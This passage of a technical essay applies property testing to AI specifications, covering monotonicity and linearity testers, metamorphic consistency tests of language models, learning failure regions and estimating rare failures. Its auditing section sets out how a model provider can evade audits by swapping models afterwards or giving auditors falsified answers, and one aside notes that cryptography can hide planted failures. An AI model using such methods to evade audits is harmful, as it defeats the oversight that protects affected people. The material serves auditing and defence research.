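The tester can do better by drawing many debt levels and comparing all of them with each other, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of draws. By the birthday paradox, this gives a two-thirds chance of catching a swapped pair after about 1,480 draws. Rubinfeld's *Monotonicity testing* shows that the number of draws needed for this list grows with the square root of its length. The same is true of the list 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4 and so on, an example from *Sublinear Notes* in which two-thirds of the entries must change for the list to be increasing.

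The distance counts how many scores are wrong and ignores the size of each error. A lender may not mind the list 2, 1, 4, 3, because each score is off by only one point. Goldreich mentions the L1 distance as an alternative. It measures the size of the changes, so it would suit a lender who cares only about large errors.

### The binary-search tester

In *Spot-Checkers*, Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) found testers that work on every list, designed to check a sorting program's output in much less time than sorting takes. Their first tester picks a random entry and compares it with random partners up to 1, 2, 4, 8 (and so on) places away on each side, so it can find pairs in the wrong order at any distance.

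Their second tester is simpler. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random position i and read its score.
2. Search for that score by binary search, as if the list were sorted. Start at the middle of the list, go left if the score there is too high and right if it is too low, and continue in the same way with the remaining half.
3. Reject if the search does not end at position i.

If two scores are equal, the tester treats the one with the lower debt as smaller.

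In the list with swapped halves, a debt of £700,000 has a score of 200,000. The search starts at £500,000, where the score is 1,000,000. Because that score is higher than 200,000, the search goes left, away from £700,000. The tester rejects, and the lender can see that the scores for these two debts are in the wrong order.

A short version of the other list (2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 7) shows what happens when neighbours are swapped. The search for 4 starts at the middle entry, 3, and goes right because 4 is larger, so it misses 4, which is on the left. The searches for 2 and 6 also fail. The searches for 1, 3, 5 and 7 succeed, and these four entries are in increasing order.

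Entries that pass always form an increasing sequence. Take two positions i < j that both pass. Their searches follow the same path until they part at some position k. Both searches reach their targets, so k lies between i and j or is one of them. The search for i either stopped at k or went left, so the score at i is no higher than the score at k. Likewise, the score at j is no lower than the score at k, so the scores at i and j are in the right order.

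Changing only the failing entries is therefore enough to sort the list. Each failing entry can take the score of the nearest passing entry to its left, or of the first passing entry if there is none to its left. So if the list is ε-far from sorted, more than a fraction ε of its entries must fail, and each round rejects with probability above ε.

With ε at 0.1, eleven rounds are enough, because 0.9^11 is about 31%, which is below the permitted one third. A binary search of a million entries visits at most 20 positions, so the test takes about 220 queries. Reducing the error probability to 1% takes 44 rounds and 880 queries. For a list of a billion entries, each round would need at most 30 queries instead of 20.

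The same proof works when debt levels have different weights. If the tester draws i from the debts of real applicants, it rejects any list that is ε-far when each debt level is weighted by its frequency among those applicants. The engineers don't need to know these weights, so the tester is distribution-free. They can also prepare all the queries in advance, because the positions that a successful search for entry i must visit depend only on i.

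According to Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, no tester can do much better, because the best possible number of queries grows in proportion to log(εn)/ε, where n is the length of the list. She also describes a tester that works for other rules about pairs. It uses a fixed set of at most n log n pairs, chosen so that any two positions are linked directly or through one position between them. Any two entries that belong to no wrong pair in this set are in the right order, because they are linked by at most two correct pairs. The tester checks (4 log n)/ε random pairs from the set, or about 800 for the lender.

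This method also works for the Lipschitz property, which here means that a score may not change by more than one point for each extra pound of debt. If the rule holds between £100 and £150, and between £150 and £200, it must hold between £100 and £200. The same set of pairs works for any requirement that passes along a chain in this way, provided that a part of the list that meets the requirement can always be extended to a whole list that meets it.

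### Robust characterisations

A list is sorted exactly when no two neighbours are in the wrong order. Checking every neighbouring pair therefore shows whether the list is sorted, but checking a random few can miss the problem even when half the entries are out of place. Rubinfeld and Sudan introduced robust characterisations to distinguish descriptions that support a sampling test from those that don't.

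A characterisation is a set of local checks, each involving only a few inputs, such that a function has the property if and only if it passes them all. It is robust if any function that passes nearly all the checks must be close to one that has the property. Robustness depends on how often the tester makes each check. Neighbouring pairs and uniformly random pairs both characterise sorted lists, but only the binary searches do so robustly.

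A proximity-oblivious tester turns such checks into a basic test that doesn't need to know ε. In the one-sided version, Goldreich requires two things of it:

1. It always accepts a function that has the property.
2. It rejects a function at distance d from the property with probability at least ϱ(d), where ϱ(d) is positive for every d above 0 and never decreases as d grows.

If the basic test uses q queries, repeating it about ln 3/ϱ(ε) times gives an ordinary tester. The total cost is

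O(q/ϱ(ε)),

which means at most a constant multiple of q/ϱ(ε). For the binary-search test, q is about log₂ n and ϱ(d) is d.

The same check can be robust for one kind of output and not for another. Suppose the lender's model only approves or refuses, and must never approve a higher debt than one it refuses. Goldreich proves that comparing two random positions works in this case, with ϱ(d) = d²/2. With ε at 0.1, this takes 220 pairs, or 440 queries, however long the list is. The violations can't be limited to swapped neighbours, because a list with only two possible outputs can't contain many separate steps up, and each wrong approval conflicts with every wrong refusal.

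Goldreich has a tester for this case that uses even fewer queries, only 42. It reads 20 evenly spaced debt levels and 22 random ones, and rejects if any of them are in the wrong order. However, ε must be known in advance to choose the spacing.

Testing takes more samples if a system that meets the specification can sometimes fail a check, for instance because the judge makes mistakes. The tester must then detect that checks fail more often than they would for such a system. This takes O(q/ϱ(ε)²) samples, where ϱ(ε) is now the gap between the two failure rates. Halving this gap quadruples the number of checks instead of doubling it.

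### Linearity, where violations can't hide

The classic robust case is the three-query linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, which checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for random x and y. Suppose f takes a string of n bits and returns one bit, and addition works bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. If f is ε-far from every linear function, the test rejects with probability at least ε. When ε is 0.1, eleven repetitions, or 33 queries, are therefore enough to reject f with probability at least 2/3, for any n.

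Even when f has few errors, the linearity check can expose them. Suppose f agrees with a linear function except on a small share d of inputs. Each of the three queries has probability d of hitting one of these errors, and a check with exactly one wrong value always fails, so the check rejects f with probability close to 3d. In the list 2, 1, 4, 3, by contrast, each entry is out of order with only one other.

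The harder case is a function that isn't close to any linear function. Raskhodnikova, in another lecture in *Sublinear Algorithms*, gives a proof that covers both cases. Write the outputs as 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, so that addition becomes multiplication. The test accepts when f(x)f(y)f(x + y) = 1, which gives

Pr[accept] = 1/2 + 1/2 × average of f(x)f(y)f(x + y).

For each linear function χ, let c(χ) be the average of f(x)χ(x) over all x. The product is 1 where f and χ agree and −1 where they differ, so c(χ) is 1 − 2 × (distance from f to χ). By Fourier analysis, f is the sum of the terms c(χ)χ over all linear functions χ, and the squares of the c(χ) add up to 1.

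Substituting this sum for f in the average produces a term for every combination of three linear functions. All of these terms average to zero unless the three functions are the same, so

Pr[accept] = 1/2 + 1/2 × Σ c(χ)³.

The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c(χ) times the sum of the squares. The squares sum to 1, so this bound equals the largest c(χ). If d is the distance from f to the nearest linear function, the largest c(χ) is 1 − 2d. The acceptance probability is therefore at most 1/2 + (1 − 2d)/2 = 1 − d, so the test rejects with probability at least d.

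Related algebraic properties are also robust, though with weaker constants. Goldreich gives a version of the linearity test for functions between any two groups (sets with an operation that behaves like addition). This test rejects with probability at least d/2 or about 1/6, whichever is smaller. He also describes a test for polynomials of degree k that needs only k + 2 queries, at evenly spaced points along a random line. A program can often use the algebra to correct a wrong value from the values at other points (self-correction), but few specifications for AI systems have this much structure.

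### When danger has many dimensions

The lender's rule involved a single quantity, but danger often depends on several. Suppose a bank's fraud model uses 20 warning signs, each present or absent, to determine whether to flag a payment. Adding a warning sign must never remove the flag. Property testers call a function that meets this requirement monotone over the Boolean cube, the set of all n-bit strings. With 20 signs there are 1,048,576 possible inputs.

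The simplest tester picks a random input, changes one random sign, and rejects if the input is flagged without the sign but not with it. Rubinfeld and Raskhodnikova both prove that if the model is ε-far from monotone, at least a fraction ε/n of these one-sign comparisons fail. The proof repairs the function one sign at a time, swapping the two outputs wherever adding the sign removes the flag. The swaps fix every violation for that sign without increasing the number of violations for any other. After all n signs, the function is monotone and the number of changed outputs is at most twice the original number of violations, so a function that needs many changes must have many violations.

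With ε at 0.1, at least 0.5% of comparisons fail, so checking 400 of them misses the problem less than 14% of the time. The share of comparisons that fail can be much smaller than the share of outputs that would have to change to make the model monotone, and the gap can grow with n. For example, if a model flags a payment exactly when one particular sign is absent, half of its outputs would have to change, but only the one comparison in 20 that involves that sign fails.

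Better testers exist for large n. The number of queries the best known tester needs grows roughly with √n, even though it chooses them all in advance. For years it was unclear whether an adaptive tester could do better, because the best lower bound for such testers grew only with the cube root of n. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) nearly closed the gap in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries*, showing that for any constant c above 0 and a suitable ε, every tester needs at least on the order of n^(1/2 − c) queries.

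The proof builds on earlier constructions that divide the inputs into a huge number of small regions, each with its own secret input bit. One function, which is monotone, outputs the value of the secret bit in each region, and the other outputs the opposite value. To tell them apart, the tester must query two inputs in the same region that differ in that region's secret bit. Changing only a few bits of an input will probably miss the secret bit, and changing many will probably move the input out of the region.

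The √n result makes little difference to the fraud model. The faster tester's query count also grows with 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for the simple one. If ε is 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the faster tester needs fewer queries only when there are more than about 100 signs.

The input distribution is a bigger problem, because these guarantees count all combinations of signs equally. A typical test payment therefore has about ten of the 20 signs, while most real payments probably have very few. Payments with two signs or fewer make up 211 of the 1,048,576 combinations, or 0.02%. A model that gets all of those wrong and everything else right would be very close to monotone by this measure, but could be useless in practice. The binary-search tester's proof works for any weights, but this tester's proof requires all inputs to count equally.

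### Combining several clauses

Real specifications have many clauses, and a natural approach is to write a tester for each. This works if all the clauses are pointwise and every input has at least one output that satisfies them all. The bank can judge each conversation against every clause and count it as a failure if it breaks any of them. Testing ten clauses this way takes the same number of conversations as testing one.

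Relational clauses don't combine so easily, because repairing one violation may cause others. Suppose a request has 100 equally likely wordings, one of which appears in the bank's policy as an example that the chatbot must refuse. One clause requires the same verdict on all 100 wordings, and another requires a refusal for the example. A chatbot that complies with the request in all 100 wordings satisfies the first clause. Changing one answer would satisfy the second, so the chatbot's distance from that clause is 1%. But satisfying both would require changing every answer, so its distance from the whole specification is 100%. With ε at 5%, a correct tester for each clause may accept this chatbot.

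In this example, querying the policy's wording and a few others would reveal the problem. In general, though, every test may need many queries. Goldreich starts with the error-correcting code mentioned earlier, which is hard to test. He defines one property as the code plus every string that starts with 0, and another as the code plus every string that starts with 1. Changing at most the first bit of any string gives it either property, so each property is trivial to test unless ε is tiny. Only strings in the code have both properties, and testing for both together takes a number of queries proportional to the length of the string.

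This problem doesn't arise when the repairs never conflict. Suppose the lender's model must approve more than half of all applications and also more than half of those from first-time buyers. Changing a refusal into an approval can't break either requirement. If the model is within 2% of one and 3% of the other, making both sets of repairs satisfies both requirements and changes at most 5% of its decisions. Goldreich proves that this works for any two properties of bit strings that still hold when zeros are changed to ones. To test both requirements with ε at 10%, the lender can test each with ε at 5% and reject the model if it fails either test.

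Clauses joined by "or" are also safe. The tester can run a test for each alternative, with enough repetitions to keep the errors small, and accept if any test accepts.

For other relational clauses, the engineers should check whether a few changes could make a system that nearly satisfies each clause satisfy all of them. If not, a system can pass every separate test and still be far from satisfying the whole specification.

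### Consistency tests for language models

Software engineers call the testing of relational specifications metamorphic testing. A metamorphic relation has the form "if the inputs are related in this way, the outputs must be related in that way". The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input and compares the two outputs, without needing to know the correct output for either input. Moshood and colleagues' tests with reworded requests follow this pattern.

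Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran a much larger study of ordinary language tasks. They collected 191 relations from 44 of the 1,024 papers they searched. Most require the output to stay the same, for example after a paraphrase, a typing error or an added irrelevant sentence. Others require it to change, for example after an added negation.

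They implemented 36 of the relations and applied them to 1,000 inputs from each of four datasets, covering question answering, logical inference, sentiment and relationships between people or things in a text. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral. In one case, they asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for a paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong.

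Across 561,267 tests, the average violation rate was 18%, but it varied greatly between relations. It was close to zero for two rules about combining inferences and 80% for a rule about swapping two entities in a one-way relationship. For example, if the first entity is the parent of the second, the model should give the opposite relationship after the swap.

These rates overstate how often the models were at fault. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 reported violations by hand, only about 60% were real. Some false reports can come from the transformations, many of which were generated by Hermes 2 without a formal check of their quality. Others can come from comparing the two outputs. For free-text answers, a program scored their similarity and counted them as equivalent above 0.8 and different below 0.4. Some relations are also debatable as specifications. Not every developer would want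 a sentence's sentiment to become stronger when its nouns and adjectives are in capitals, as one relation requires.

Metamorphic tests also miss consistent errors, since a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes. Cho and colleagues found that labelled answers detected more faults, although the relations caught some that the labels missed. The three models they tested are now several generations old, so the violation rates are weak evidence about current models. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper about the software from this study, calls the use of metamorphic testing on language models "unexpectedly underexplored".

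### Are these relations robust?

A violation rate measures the share of comparisons that fail. Inferring how far a model is from meeting the specification requires a proof of robustness. Most of the 191 relations appear to have no such proof, although one is easy to work out for some simple relations.

The check is robust when the inputs form separate pairs, such as the lender's applications that differ only in name, because the distance is then half the violation rate.

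Testing works almost as well on groups of paraphrases. Suppose a chatbot must comply with every wording in a group or refuse them all, but gives the less common verdict on a share m of them. The smallest change that makes the group consistent is to switch the verdicts on that share. Two wordings drawn independently from the group get different verdicts with probability 2m(1 − m), which is at least m because m can't exceed 1/2. A check that draws a group and compares two of its wordings therefore fails with probability at least equal to the chatbot's distance from the specification. With ε at 0.1, eleven checks, or 22 queries, are enough, as long as the tester draws groups and wordings with the probabilities used to measure distance.

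Many metamorphic tests make only a small change to the source input, which can be much less effective than choosing two inputs independently. Suppose a request contains ten words, each with one synonym, and the chatbot refuses only if one particular word appears in its original form. It then refuses half of the 1,024 possible wordings. Replacing one random word changes the verdict one time in ten, while two independently chosen wordings get different verdicts half the time. The difference can be larger if 1,000 wordings form a chain in which each is a slight edit of the one before. If the verdict changes once, in the middle, only one of the 999 steps reveals it, while two independently chosen wordings still get different verdicts about half the time. Comparing neighbours in the lender's list has the same weakness.

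Engineers can avoid this problem by thoroughly rewording each request in several ways and comparing the system's responses with each other. But a language model used to write the rewordings may never produce some kinds of wording, such as slang or broken grammar, so the test won't show how the system handles them.

Groups of paraphrases also lack clear boundaries. A long series of small edits, each of which seems to preserve the meaning, can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. If the specification requires the same verdict after every small edit, it requires the same verdict on both requests, so a chatbot that answers the harmless one and refuses the harmful one violates it. Before testing for consistency, engineers therefore have to decide which wordings belong together and check that no group contains requests that deserve different answers.

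## Testing for failures or learning where they are

When a test shows that a chatbot fails too often, the engineers repairing it also need to know which inputs cause the failures. Finding those inputs is a learning problem. Suppose the bank's chatbot quotes fees for transfers abroad, and some quotes are wrong. Whether a quote is wrong depends only on the amount transferred. Let f(x) be 1 if the quote for amount x is wrong and 0 if it is right. A tester decides whether f is 0 everywhere or is 1 for more than a share ε of transfers. A learner outputs an approximate description of f, such as "wrong from £2,000 to £2,150".

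### What a learner may assume

Goldreich's definition requires nothing of a learner when f lies outside the class the learner assumes. Suppose the learner assumes that the wrong amounts form a single range, but they form two. It still meets the definition if it reports only one of the ranges, reports a single range that covers both and the gap between them, or stops without an answer.

A tester gets no such allowance and must usually reject f if it is ε-far from having a single failing range. Ron therefore recommends testing before learning. The engineers can test whether a simple class fits the failures before they trust a learner that assumes it does.

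Agnostic learners don't need the assumption. They search for the best description in their class, however bad it is. But if the wrong amounts form two ranges far apart, even the best single range leaves one out or includes many correct quotes.

### Turning a learner into a tester

Any learner for a property can be turned into a tester that needs only slightly more data. Goldreich's construction has three steps:

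1. Run the learner on f with its accuracy set to 0.3ε, and call its output h.
2. Check whether h is within 0.3ε of some function with the property. If not, reject.
3. Draw fresh samples, estimate the distance between f and h, and reject if the estimate is above 0.5ε.

If f has the property, the learner succeeds with probability at least 2/3. When it succeeds, h is within 0.3ε of f, so h passes the second step, and with enough samples it passes the third with probability at least 0.9. The tester therefore accepts with probability at least 0.6.

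If f is ε-far from the property, the learner may output any function h. If h passes the second step, some function with the property lies within 0.3ε of h. That function is more than ε away from f, so h is more than 0.7ε away from f. The third step then rejects with probability at least 0.9.

The acceptance probability of 0.6 is a little too low. To fix this, the tester can accept without looking at f one time in five. It then accepts functions with the property with probability at least 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 and rejects ε-far functions with probability at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, both above 2/3. If the learner needs q(ε) queries for accuracy ε, the tester needs

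q(0.3ε) + O(1/ε).

The second term is the number of fresh samples needed to compare h with f. When ε is 1%, about 2,030 are enough for a tester that accepts when h and f disagree on at most nine of them.

A proper learner always outputs a function from the class it assumes, so the second step is a simple membership check, and an accuracy of 0.7ε is enough in the first. With other learners, the tester can't skip the second step. Ron points out that f might be far from the property while h, which also lacks the property, matches f closely. Comparing h with f on fresh samples would then find nothing wrong.

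The second step uses no data, but it can take an enormous amount of computation. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of rules with a fixed number of alternatives, such as "refuse if every condition on at least one of lists A, B and C holds". A fast learner exists for such rules if its answer can take a different form from the rule. But a fast tester that works from samples, whatever their distribution, would give a fast algorithm for a problem that nobody expects to have one.

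That problem is to decide whether any rule of this form fits a given set of t labelled examples. Suppose the tester samples uniformly from those t examples, with ε just below 1/t. If every rule gets at least one example wrong, the function is ε-far and the tester must reject, so its verdict would show whether any rule fits. The obstacle is computing time, as the number of samples stays small.

### How much cheaper testing can be

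Testing can require very few samples even when learning is infeasible. Goldreich and colleagues give an example using functions that take n bits and return one bit. The output must be 1 whenever the input begins with 1, and can be anything when it begins with 0.

A tester can check this by drawing random samples and rejecting if any input that begins with a 1 has the output 0. As in the leak test, the number of samples depends only on ε and the permitted error. With ε at 0.1, 11 samples are enough for any n and any input distribution.

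A learner also has to describe the outputs on the other half of the inputs, where no output gives any information about another. If these outputs are random, the learner can only guess the ones it hasn't seen, and half its guesses will be wrong. With n = 30 and all inputs equally likely, it then needs about 984 million samples to lower its average error to 10%, and each extra bit doubles that number.

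This is a pointwise specification, with one acceptable output for half the inputs and two for the rest. The bank's rule against leaks has the same form. The chatbot may give any harmless reply, and the tester doesn't have to predict which one. Learning only the failure set is no easier for the engineers if the failures can be scattered in any pattern.

Testing can also take far fewer queries than learning when the function has a lot of structure. The linearity test needs 33 queries with ε at 0.1, however long the input is. Learning a linear function of 1,000 bits takes at least 1,000 queries, because each answer gives one equation and the function has 1,000 unknown coefficients.

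For other classes, the samples contain enough information to identify the function, but extracting it takes too long. Goldreich and colleagues describe functions that undo a kind of encryption. A tester can encrypt each output again and check that it gets the input back, while a learner would have to break the encryption. (Similar cryptography can hide failures that someone has planted.)

### When testing costs almost as much as learning

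The engineers may want to test whether the wrong amounts form at most k ranges before using a learner that assumes this. Wrong quotes alone don't violate this property, even if there are 100 of them. The number of quotes the engineers need to check depends on how flexible the class of allowed failure patterns is.

Learning theorists measure a class's flexibility by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. A single range can produce all four patterns on two amounts. On three amounts, it can't include the first and third without the second, so its VC dimension is 2. For k ranges, it is 2k. With ε fixed, the number of samples a learner needs is proportional to the VC dimension.

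*VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) compares this with the number of samples a tester needs. Its bounds cover distribution-free testers that see only random samples. The table also includes halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as a simple credit score does. It leaves out constant factors and treats ε as fixed.

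| Class | Samples to learn | Samples to test, distribution known | Samples to test, distribution unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most k ranges | k | at most √k | at least k/log k |
| Halfspaces with n features | n | at most √n (for normally distributed features) | at least n/log n |

If k rises from 100 to 10,000, a learner needs a hundred times as many samples. A tester that knows the distribution needs at most ten times as many. If the tester doesn't know the distribution, the lower bound on the number of samples it needs grows about fiftyfold, so checking the learner's assumption takes almost as many samples as learning.

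The proof relies on the fact that it is hard to tell how many different inputs are in use. Suppose k is 500, and someone decides by coin flips whether the chatbot misquotes each of 5,000 possible amounts. If customers use only 1,000 of these amounts, the tester must accept, because 500 ranges can fit any pattern of misquotes on 1,000 amounts.

If customers use all 5,000 amounts equally often, the wrong ones form about 1,250 separate runs. Changing one quote can remove at most one run, so getting down to 500 runs takes at least 750 changes, or 15% of the amounts. A tester with ε set to 10% must now reject.

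The samples look much the same in both cases, because each new amount comes with the result of a coin flip. The tester can tell the cases apart only by estimating how many amounts customers use. Repeated amounts give some indication, but a few amounts used with unequal frequency can produce much the same pattern of repeats as many amounts. Earlier work by Valiant and Valiant, and by Wu and Yang, showed that distinguishing small from large numbers of possible values takes on the order of n/log n samples, where n is the number of candidates.

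Testing takes far fewer samples when a few outputs can prove a violation. A single leak proves that a chatbot violates a rule against leaks, and two scores in the wrong order prove that a model isn't monotone. But proving that the wrong amounts form more than 500 ranges takes more than 1,000 outputs. Blais and colleagues show that distribution-free testers need far fewer samples than learners for monotone functions and for juntas, which depend on only a few of their input features.

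### Cheap inputs and expensive outputs

Halevy and Kushilevitz studied distribution-free testers that can also query any input they choose. Queries don't always make up for not knowing the distribution. Several graph properties, including being bipartite, are easy to test when every pair of vertices has equal weight, but Goldreich and colleagues note that no distribution-free tester exists for them.

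In many applications, made-up inputs aren't useful anyway. In *Active Property Testing*, Balcan, Blais and colleagues (2011) describe earlier experiments in which a learning algorithm constructed its own images of handwritten digits for labelling, which worked poorly. Images of real digits are a tiny fraction of all possible images. Similarly, a conversation that a program assembles from random parts may be unlike anything a customer would write.

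Balcan and colleagues therefore propose active testing. The tester receives a large pool of inputs from the real distribution, without their outputs, and requests the outputs of only a few. This suits the bank, which has many logged conversations but has to run the new chatbot and pay a judge for each one it tests.

For unions of k ranges, an active tester needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ outputs, regardless of k or the input distribution. The test measures how often the output changes when the input moves slightly. A union of k ranges has at most 2k edges, so two very close inputs rarely fall on opposite sides of an edge.

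A fixed number of queries is not enough for this property in Halevy and Kushilevitz's model. The active tester has an advantage because it can see where the distribution is concentrated from a pool of inputs that don't count as queries. But the pool must be large. *Active Tolerant Testing* (2017) reduces the size needed for an unknown distribution from the order of k²/ε⁶ inputs to (k/ε) log(1/ε). Blais and colleagues' lower bound shows that, for fixed ε, the pool can't be made much smaller.

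The saving in outputs may not matter much for small k, because with ε at 10%, 1/ε⁴ is already 10,000 before multiplying by the unknown constant. Active testing also helps less with some other classes. For halfspaces with normally distributed features, the number of outputs must grow at least roughly with the cube root of the number of features. If the property is that the output copies one of n input bits, testing for it and learning which bit it is both take on the order of log n outputs.

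### Finding the edges of a failing range

A learner needs far fewer tests when it can choose its own inputs and its assumption holds. Suppose the chatbot misquotes the fee for a single range of amounts that covers 1% of transfers. The engineers place each amount on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the fraction of transfers it exceeds, so an amount larger than 37% of transfers is at 0.37. The failing range then has length 0.01.

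With 299 random samples, the chance of missing this range is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. To locate it, the engineers need a learner with an error below 1%, because the description "no quotes are wrong" already has an error of only 1%. They decide to find each edge to within 0.0005, so the total error is at most a tenth of the range.

Bisection finds the edges of the failing interval with few queries. The engineers start from a failing position in their sample. The upper edge lies between that position and 1, so they test the midpoint. If the midpoint fails, the edge is above it; otherwise, the edge is below. Each query halves the remaining interval, and eleven halvings reduce an interval of length 1 to 1/2,048, just under 0.0005. Finding both edges to that precision takes at most 22 queries, and typically about eight if the engineers start from the nearest passing samples instead of the ends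 of the scale.

Random samples alone would locate an edge only if one landed close to it. The chance that n samples all miss the last 0.0005 inside a given edge is about e^(−0.0005n). To keep this chance below 2.5% for each edge, and so keep the chance of missing at either edge below 5%, the engineers would need about 7,400 samples. The table compares the two methods as the required accuracy increases.

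| Accuracy at each edge | Random samples only | 299 random samples, then bisection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 7,400 | 321 |
| 0.00005 | 74,000 | 329 |
| 0.000005 | 740,000 | 335 |

### When bisection goes wrong

Bisection can give a badly wrong answer if there are several failing ranges. Suppose quotes are wrong from 0.30 to 0.31 and from 0.65 to 0.66, and the engineers start from a failing position at 0.305. The midpoint between this and 1 is 0.6525, which also fails, so they conclude that the upper edge is higher and eventually place it at 0.66. They then report that all quotes from 0.30 to 0.66 are wrong, or 36% of transfers, when the true figure is 2%.

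Goldreich's construction includes fresh samples to catch mistakes like this one. The description is wrong for 34% of transfers, so ten fresh samples have a 98% chance of including at least one that contradicts it.

Even if the engineers know how many ranges there are, they still have to find each one before they can bisect. If ten ranges each cover 0.1% of transfers, 299 samples will probably hit at least one. Hitting all ten with 95% confidence takes about 5,300. Bisection then adds at most 220 queries, so the search accounts for almost all of the queries. Stratified sampling can shorten the search if the engineers have some idea where to look.

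The chatbot's outputs may also be random. If it gets only half its quotes wrong within the failing range, one correct quote doesn't show that an amount is outside that range. If each query is run ten times, bisection takes up to 220 runs, and the chance of being misled is about 0.1% at a given amount and at most about 2% over all 22 queries.

The number of queries also grows when failures depend on several features. Suppose failures occur only when each of 20 numerical features lies between a lower and an upper limit. The engineers can find all 40 limits in at most 440 queries by bisecting along one feature at a time while holding the others fixed.

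This works only because the failures fill a box whose sides line up with the features. If the failures depend on a combination of features, such as a transfer that is large compared with the customer's income, the limit on one feature changes with the value of another. Testing every combination would take 10^20 tests, even if the engineers divided each of the 20 features into only ten steps.

Conversations are harder still, because there is no midpoint between a complaint about a fee and a question about a will. The engineers can bisect on the few numbers in a conversation, such as an amount or a date. They can also shorten a failing conversation by deleting parts of it as long as it keeps failing, much as QuickCheck shrinks its examples. They still have to guess which other conversations fail for the same reason.

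### Auditing a model that can change

Bisection works because assuming a single range lets an auditor infer many outputs from a few. The auditor can't make these inferences if the model could belong to a class of models that can fit any pattern of outputs. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) shows how a company could exploit this.

They use a framework by Yan and Zhang. A company tells an auditor what class of model it uses, such as decision trees of a certain depth, and the auditor then queries the model. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model in the class that gives the same outputs on the audited inputs. The auditor could detect a change in those outputs by repeating the queries.

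The audit measures demographic parity, the difference between the rates at which a model approves people from two groups. The auditor wants to choose inputs that leave the company little room to change this difference later. Godinot and colleagues prove that if the class can fit any pattern of outputs, the range of differences still open to the company is

2 − (audited share of group A + audited share of group B).

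The proof uses the fact that the company must keep the audited outputs but can approve everyone else in group A and refuse everyone else in group B, or do the reverse. Only the number of people audited in each group therefore matters, so an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers does no better than one who picks people at random from each group.

Suppose a lender has a million applications, half from each group, and an auditor checks 1,500 from each. The formula gives 1.994, close to the maximum of 2. To reduce it to 0.1, the auditor would have to check 95% of the applications. Yet 3,000 random applications are enough to estimate the current model's difference to within about four percentage points, with 95% confidence. The result doesn't undermine this estimate, but the estimate doesn't carry over to a later model.

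Real model classes can't fit every pattern, so Godinot and colleagues also considered a model that memorises a limited number of outputs and returns 0 for all other inputs. With 1,000 possible inputs and a model that could memorise 500 outputs, even the best choice of 300 inputs to audit left a range of about 1. When the audit covered 100 inputs and the model could memorise more than about 700 outputs, the best choice was no better than a random one.

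They then trained linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets about students, criminal defendants and incomes, with 500 settings in all. They measured each model class's capacity by how well it could fit random labels. The higher the capacity, the more room the company had after a random audit of 10% of the data. On two of the datasets, it came close to the maximum.

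The settings that gave the most accurate predictions were mostly easy to audit, so an honest company would often choose a suitable class anyway. But a dishonest one could choose the class hardest to audit and, in most cases, lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to send queries, such as direct access to the model or a certificate they can check.

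The experiments cover only small models with two possible outputs. Large language models can memorise far more, so audits of them probably leave at least as much room for later changes.

Later work covers companies that give auditors different answers from those they give customers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study auditors who already know the correct answers for some inputs and distrust any model that gets too many of them wrong. They prove that this check doesn't help if the company knows exactly which models the auditor would find plausible and at least one of them is fair, because the company can copy that model's answers during the audit. The auditor therefore has to keep the known answers secret.

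A company may need to falsify very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that the number is at least

(true difference − permitted difference) × size of the smaller group in the audit.

In an audit of 400 people, half from each group, hiding an excess of one percentage point takes two false answers, and hiding ten points takes 20. If the groups are unequal and the smaller one has only 40 people, hiding ten points can take as few as four.

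The auditor can include some inputs for which it already has the model's real answers, perhaps obtained by posing as an ordinary customer. With 20 such inputs that the company can't recognise, the auditor has a 64% chance of catching at least one false answer if 20 of 400 answers are false, but less than a 10% chance if only two are.

The 2026 paper therefore proposes hiding the audit inputs in a much larger set. The company must answer the whole set and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves only the answers it wants, using a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal which ones they are. Because the company can't adjust just those answers, Godinot and colleagues prove that it has to falsify many more to hide the same difference. If the company later changes its model, the auditor has to test again with new inputs.

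## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes even more samples than ruling it out. If a chatbot has failure mass p, a random sample of n conversations contains about np leaks, and this number typically varies by √(np). The relative standard error of the estimated leak rate is therefore about

1/√(np).

To estimate the leak rate with an error of 10%, the bank has to see about 100 leaks. If the chatbot leaks once in a million conversations, that takes 100 million conversations. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses would need only 10 million, but in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) consider the cost of a precise estimate prohibitive even at that failure rate.

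Several methods need far fewer samples, but each assumes something about where the failures are or how their frequency changes. If that assumption is false, the estimate can be badly wrong.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the engineers draw their test conversations from a distribution that favours failures, then correct for having done so. Let D(x) be the probability of conversation x in real traffic. The method has four steps:

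1. Choose a proposal distribution Q, under which leaks should be more common than under D.
2. Draw n conversations from Q and judge each one.
3. Give every leak x the weight D(x)/Q(x). A conversation that is 50 times as common in the test as in real traffic counts as one-fiftieth of a leak.
4. Add up the weights and divide by n.

On average, the result is exactly the failure mass, because Q cancels out. Summing over all conversations x that contain a leak,

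Σ Q(x) × D(x)/Q(x) = Σ D(x) = p.

This works for any Q that can produce every leaking conversation that occurs in real traffic.

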